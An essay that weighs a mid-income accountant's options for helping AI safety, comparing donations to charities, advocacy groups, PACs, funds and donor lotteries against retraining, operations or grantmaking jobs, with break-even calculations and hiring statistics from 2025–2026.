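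The accountant gives up much less than this by choosing a 501(c)(4). A single person's standard deduction in 2026 is about $16,000, and she gets it whether or not she donates. Unless she has other large deductions, such as mortgage interest, itemising a $14,000 gift won't save her anything, so the two kinds of gift cost her nearly the same. An employer's matching scheme could change this, since it might double her gift to a 501(c)(3) but add nothing to a gift to a 501(c)(4).

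Michael Dickens, who publishes detailed accounts of his own giving, replied that the line between research and advocacy matters more than tax status. Several 501(c)(3) groups do advocacy, including MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers. He thought nearly all of them were short of money too, because most big funders dislike this kind of advocacy. The original writer answered that foundations can at least choose to fund a 501(c)(3). Dickens agreed in principle but saw little sign that this mattered much in practice. His distinction seems more useful to a small donor because it doesn't rule out 501(c)(3) groups that are just as neglected. Dickens noted in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the exceptions among big funders, was matching 2025 gifts to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade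 up to $900,000.

Election campaigns have a more specific need for small donors because US law caps what each person can give. The limit is about $7,000 per candidate, so the accountant could give a campaign as much as a billionaire could, and her $14,000 would cover two full contributions. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group, told Dickens that its political action committee (PAC) depends on small donors for the same reason. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, wrote in *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed five times as effective as the best 501(c)(4)s. He published no calculation and offered details only to US permanent residents giving at least $20,000.

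Since then, a lot of money has arrived through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that safety-minded super PACs had become a major force in the midterm elections. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a group supporting the California candidate Scott Wiener. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC that began with more than $100 million, had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the quarter.

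The safety side can now compete in elections, and a gift made now would go towards later races anyway. The caps still make small contributions useful, but backing candidates is risky. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law whose campaign Dickens had considered supporting, lost his primary after Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. The gap more likely remains among groups that campaign for stricter limits than AI companies want, or that refuse those companies' money. Even there, the accountant may not be able to help. ControlAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI and was tentatively Dickens's favourite 501(c)(4), was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000 in spring 2026, which is about seven years of her donations.

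### Giving now or later

In 2024, Todd expected other donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which made early gifts especially valuable. Others made the same argument before Anthropic's listing. New donors will at first choose mostly from existing organisations, so someone who helps start one now may decide what those donors later expand. Organisations also need time to hire people and earn the trust of legislators, and money that arrives in 2028 cannot make up for a late start.

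The main reason to wait is that AI shares might crash, leaving good projects without money. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude and thought it was, if anything, too low.

Suppose a dollar given today does 1 unit of good, while a dollar she saves will do 0.5 if the new money arrives as planned and 4 if there's a crash. With a 10% chance of a crash, the saved dollar is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85, so she should give now. She should wait if the chance is above about 14%. But 4 is too high if the crash comes from AI stalling, as another reply in Chen's post suggests. With 2 units instead, she should wait only if the chance of a crash is above one in three.

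The accountant also has less reason to save than a rich donor does, because her salary would let her give after a crash anyway.

### Choosing without expertise

All these estimates assume that the donor picks well, and an accountant may not. A group may be short of money because several competent grantmakers have already rejected it. If ten funders assess a weak project and nine see its flaws, it can still get money from the tenth, and a donor who looks only for neglected projects is likely to be the tenth. Todd warned in 2021 that the large grantmakers had already considered and rejected many of the organisations that claimed to need money.

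Dickens wrote that he isn't qualified to evaluate AI policy groups, but that he trusts nobody else enough to do it for him. He thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He began seriously researching political groups in late September 2025, and a month later he still had too many open questions to reach a view. At the accountant's salary, even one 40-hour week of such research is worth about $1,400, a tenth of her gift, and it might not improve her choice.

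She can give to a fund instead, such as Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. She gains professional judgement but gives up her say over the money and some of the advantages her own gift had over a large donor's. If the fund supports the same groups as Coefficient Giving, her money again displaces Coefficient's. A fund that is a 501(c)(3) can also do little to support political work. Critics of pooling add that funds average out donors' differing views, so unusual projects go unfunded.

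Regranting leaves the choice to individuals. Manifund gives budgets to people who know the field, and they make small, early grants, much as angel investors do with start-ups. This reaches projects that a committee might miss, but the donor has to rely on one person's judgement and contacts. Lightcone Commons falls in between. A donor can read the applications and most of the evaluations, follow one or more paid evaluators, and see where her money would go before committing it. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving that round. The fee is 5% of the grants, or about $700 on $14,000. The platform had completed only one round when it published this description, so its evaluators have little track record there. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose annual guide to nonprofits has helped many small donors choose, didn't have time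 to update it this year. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) focused on Lightcone Commons instead.

Careful research isn't worth the time for a small gift, but a donor lottery can make it worthwhile. If twenty people each put in $14,000, one of them, drawn at random, decides where the whole $280,000 goes. The accountant has a 5% chance of winning, so on average she still directs $14,000, but she does the week of research only if she wins. With $280,000 she could also meet ControlAI's minimum, or ask Coefficient Giving for the advice it reserves for large donors. Todd said in 2021 that he would probably enter a donor lottery and, if he won, think hard about whom to trust with the money. The drawback is a 95% chance that a stranger decides where her $14,000 goes. A lottery also doesn't help with capped campaign contributions, because their total depends on the number of donors, not the size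 of the pot.

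## Giving compared with working, for someone without expertise

Hiring managers in AI safety keep reporting that they can't find enough people, but they mostly lack experienced ones, so the shortage is less encouraging for the accountant than it sounds. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, found shortages of grantmakers, senior operations staff and researchers who can manage others. Openings for generalists, meaning people who do neither research nor policy, often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The reviewer had been around AI safety for only four months and based that last point on anecdotes.

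80,000 Hours describes the same pattern in its 2026 review of fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting and training people for AI safety and running the programmes that support them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, it heard from only a few qualified people.

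The shortage of capable applicants affects both *p*, the accountant's chance of getting a job, and *D*, the extra good she would do over the next candidate. If only one or two applicants can do a job well, *D* is large for them, and *p* is close to zero for everyone else. So the shortage is no reason for the accountant to quit her current job unless she has grounds to think she is one of the few who could do the new one well.

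### Hiring odds

Newcomers usually enter AI safety through fellowships, which train them for a few months. MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Of the 445 people who selected its policy and strategy track, 17 got offers (3.8%), but applicants could select several tracks, so some of those 17 offers may have been for technical work. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, puts its acceptance rate at around 3% and that of comparable programmes at 1–5%. SPAR, an unpaid, part-time online programme, accepted about 20% of people who applied to several of its projects in autumn 2025, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*.

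The accountant's own odds are probably lower, because these programmes mostly look for researchers. In its largest track, MATS weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. Applying to more programmes helps less than it seems to, because the same gap in her CV would count against her every time. Ten applications with a 4% chance each would give her about a one-in-three chance of at least one offer only if the results were independent.

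Applying also takes time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) reports that a MATS application took 22 hours, including a coding assessment and a work test. At the accountant's pay of roughly $35 an hour, that time is worth about $770, though she could reuse many of her answers in other applications. If she enjoys writing applications, she can value the time at less, as *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* suggests.

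Some jobs are rarely advertised. In a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*, an April 2026 post that urged donors to fund political advocacy instead, a UK lobbyist reported looking for an AI safety role for 6 to 12 months and seeing one or two. The lobbyist had five or six years' experience and a strong network in the relevant government departments. This is one person's experience in one country, but it suggests that advocacy there is shorter of paid positions than of candidates. If so, a donation that funds a position may do more than another application.

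### Roles that need no technical background

Operations looks like the accountant's best route. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, describes senior jobs such as chief operating officer and chief of staff as the hardest to fill. A top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of staff to 30, or from 30 to 100. Employers also want candidates who know the field's arguments and the organisation's priorities, which they call context. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary nonprofit, and its operations lead has to understand why.

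The bar is lower for narrower jobs, such as setting up HR or IT systems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* groups these with finance and law, as work for which organisations can usually hire from outside the field. This makes it easier for the accountant to get a job, but she adds less by taking it. An employer that can choose from every competent accountant nearby has a good second choice, so *D* may be close to zero. She would add more at a small organisation that needs one person to do the books, run the hiring and deal with the landlord, but there she would need the context too.

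Working directly may not require much of a pay cut. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* listed an operations job at Forethought in Oxford at £75,000–£100,000 in summer 2026. It also listed a senior communications job at $60,000–$80,000. The accountant earns $70,000, so she could perhaps take such a job and keep donating, in which case *D* wouldn't have to be as large.

80,000 Hours says fieldbuilding requires no particular experience or credentials, only commitment to the cause and traits such as people skills and versatility. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by a fieldbuilder who got started through a six-month full-time fellowship, suggests that even junior fieldbuilders need a deep understanding of the risks and a broad network. Places on such fellowships are scarce. Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, estimated that about 2,000 research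 fellows would train in 2026, but only about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. MATS opened a founding and fieldbuilding track that autumn. It offered fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals, for ten weeks (MATS, 2026).

Communications and advocacy jobs usually require a relevant background. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* lists political staffing, campaigns, public relations, journalism and lobbying, and suggests that people without experience in any of these consider spending a year in such a job first. It warns that the job market is still small. AI safety leaders in one survey named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance, but applicants won't benefit from that need until someone funds the jobs.

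In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, wrote that she spent six months treating her paid work as a side project while looking for work in AI safety. She redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took a course and went to a conference. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract. Someone in communications replied that people should stop calling the field "bottlenecked on generalists", since applicants wouldn't need to do months of unpaid work if demand were really so high. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, said candidates should show that they have succeeded at the kind of work they're applying for. He also admitted that he didn't know how to write an advertisement that would attract highly skilled people and not merely confident ones. Asking people he trusted for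 referrals worked better, but it meant he didn't hire outside his circle.

Grantmakers are in great demand, but the career is hard to enter. In its review of the career, 80,000 Hours says applicants need to know the basics of AI safety and should preferably have worked in the field, though a strong background in a related area can partly make up for this. Even entry-level jobs are hard to get, because funders are careful about whom they trust with millions of dollars.

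Some grantmakers started young. Julian Hazell, now at the Astralis Foundation, got his first full-time AI safety job at Coefficient Giving straight after graduate school. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports one grantmaker's view that hiring a committed young person and letting them learn is usually a better bet than hiring an experienced outsider. If other funders agree, the accountant's years of work elsewhere will count for less than she might hope. But she already knows how to read a budget, and she could still start as an assistant to a grantmaker or practise by publishing her reasoning about where to donate, which she has to decide anyway.

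### When a year of retraining pays off

In an invented example, a donor gives $20,000 a year, and *D* is the yearly donation that would do as much good as hiring her instead of the next-best candidate. If she applies while still employed and is rejected, she loses only some time. She should accept an offer if *D* is more than $20,000.

Now suppose she stops work for a year to retrain, with four years left after that. If she had kept her job, she would have given $100,000 over the five years. If she retrains, she gives nothing in the first year. With probability *p*, she then gets a job worth *D* a year for four years. Otherwise she goes back to her old job and gives $80,000 over the same period. The two plans do equal good when

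4*pD* + (1 − *p*) × 80,000 = 100,000

which simplifies to

*D* = 20,000 + 20,000/(4*p*)

The first $20,000 replaces the donation she stops making each year once she has the new job. The other term makes up for the year without donations. At a 10% chance of success, she would do 0.4 years of direct work on average, so each year of it has to make up for $50,000 in missed donations. This brings the break-even value of *D* to $70,000. The table also includes other time spans.

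| Chance of getting a job | 2 years left | 4 years left | 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $220,000 | $120,000 | about $64,000 |
| 10% | $120,000 | $70,000 | about $42,000 |
| 40% | $45,000 | $32,500 | about $26,000 |

At 10%, the new job has to be worth three and a half times her donations. Few employers would value a newcomer that much more than their second choice, unless the second choice was very weak.

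The formula leaves out her lost pay. If she lives on $40,000 of savings that she would eventually have donated, the year costs $60,000 in donations, and the break-even at 10% rises from $70,000 to $170,000. Even if she would not have donated the savings, she still needs to have them. *Earning to Save* recommends giving only about 1% of disposable income and saving at least 10% of net income before taking time off to learn a new skill. A funded fellowship would reduce this cost.

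Other omissions favour retraining. If new donors make her later gifts half as valuable, she gives up less by changing jobs. The break-even then falls to $60,000 at 10% and $22,500 at 40%, with *D* in today's dollars. A failed attempt may also leave her with useful knowledge and contacts, though her old employer may not take her back at the same salary.

### Celeste and Nottingham on earning to give

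The blogger Celeste argues in *Have we forgotten about earning to give* that most people should get good at a well-paid job and donate, unless they are "a genius or a saint". Celeste's example is a tech worker in London who spends €45,000 a year. If the worker's after-tax income rises from €55,000 to €100,000, the amount left to donate rises from €10,000 to €55,000, so the donation is five and a half times as large although income has not quite doubled. Similarly, if the accountant's spending stayed the same, a raise of $10,000 after tax would increase her $14,000 gift by about 70%.

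In a footnote, though, Celeste calls AI safety "kind of an exception", because it needs very good people and money can't simply solve that. This makes the post weaker advice for people who care mainly about AI. But the exception is for very good people, so it may not apply to an accountant whom an employer could easily replace.

In *A rapid response to Celeste re e2g*, Lydia Nottingham replied that AI is moving too fast for this plan. Nottingham expected that Anthropic's employees would soon have billions to give, and that cheaper AI labour would replace Celeste's tech worker in roughly two to six years, so the worker might donate less than $100,000–300,000 in total. Nottingham also thought that people should aim to earn to give only if they are trying for very large donations over a lifetime, because a few people earn far more than the rest. This is a good reason for the accountant not to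 retrain as a trader, but it doesn't count against donating from her current job.

In the comments, Celeste apparently found the point about Anthropic's billions convincing but doubted that such powerful AI was coming soon. The tech worker could also pay for other people's careers in AI safety. Celeste conceded that creating new jobs, or making ordinary ones useful, might do more good than taking an existing job in the movement. An academic, for example, could use a post to do research that would otherwise not happen.

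If timelines are short and AI takes over the accountant's job in two years, she will give only another $28,000. But a year of retraining would use up half that time, and an AI that can do her present job could probably do a nonprofit's accounts as well. Her money would also arrive while some projects still lack funding. So short timelines are a reason to give now and to apply for jobs she could already do, and a reason against any plan that takes years to produce results, including Celeste's.

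If advanced AI is decades away, the accountant has time to do good through either a lucrative career or retraining. Large new donations could still make her later gifts less valuable, but when one of Nottingham's two arguments is weaker, the other tends to be weaker too. If AI progresses slowly enough for her to keep her job, AI companies may also disappoint their investors, which would reduce the expected donations.

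Her job could also change without disappearing. Todd pointed out in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images. AI that does this part well might make them 20–30% more productive, and hospitals might then hire more of them. He was much less sure about the long term. An accountant who advises clients may keep her salary longer than one who mainly processes invoices.

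The strongest objection to Celeste's default applies regardless of timelines. People who assume they are replaceable may not apply, which can leave an employer with a weaker choice. A Giving What We Can employee commented on Celeste's blog, ceselder, that some software developers would have done the employee's job much better but never applied, and that their extra donations don't make up for it. The accountant can't tell from outside how good the other applicants are. Applying for a few jobs would tell her more, and she can keep donating while she waits to hear back.

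### Earning to give at an AI company

An AI company might pay the accountant more than her current employer does, but 80,000 Hours' definition of earning to give requires the work itself to be harmless or beneficial. Someone who fears a catastrophe from AI can't easily assume that working for a company racing to build AI is harmless.

She could answer that the company would otherwise hire an equally good accountant, so she would barely speed it up. If the job let her give $30,000 more a year, it would do good overall as long as that money did more good than the extra harm she caused. This argument is reasonable for a routine finance job but weak for a job in which she would be unusually useful to the company. She also can't consistently use it while claiming that she would make a large difference in the same role at a nonprofit.

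The chance to influence an AI company from within is a weaker reason for her to join. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies' employees have leverage because their talent is so rare, and cites the 2018 letter from more than 3,000 Google staff that halted the use of the company's AI for military targeting. Accountants are easier to find, so she would have less leverage. Working among people who don't share her concerns might also change what she wants to do with the money. One commenter on Celeste's blog, who quit a quantitative trading firm after discovering white-collar crime there, warned that such places gradually make people accept things they shouldn't.

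At an AI company, her income would also depend on AI valuations, especially if she received shares. If valuations crashed, she could lose her job or much of her wealth just as other donors cut back. A nonprofit job carries a similar risk, because funders might stop paying for it. An ordinary accounting job at an unrelated business largely avoids both risks.

### Combining the two

She can give and volunteer at the same time. 80,000 Hours suggests volunteering part-time for a grassroots advocacy group or an election campaign, such as by phoning voters or helping with operations. People who already know the field can sometimes lead discussions on introductory courses. If she volunteers in the evenings, she can keep giving $14,000 and get to know people who might later hire her. Giving up one working day a week would cost her a fifth of her salary, which is $14,000 before tax, so the volunteering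 would have to be worth most of her donation.

Unpaid work has its own risks. Marais had heard "whispers of exploitation" of people who want to help and need experience to get a job. Mark Aiken, a commenter on her post, proposed short paid assignments instead, such as streamlining an organisation's recruitment or reviewing its legal templates. The accountant could offer to prepare one set of year-end accounts during her holiday. After seeing her work, the organisation could give her a better answer about whether it would rather have her work for it or donate her $14,000.
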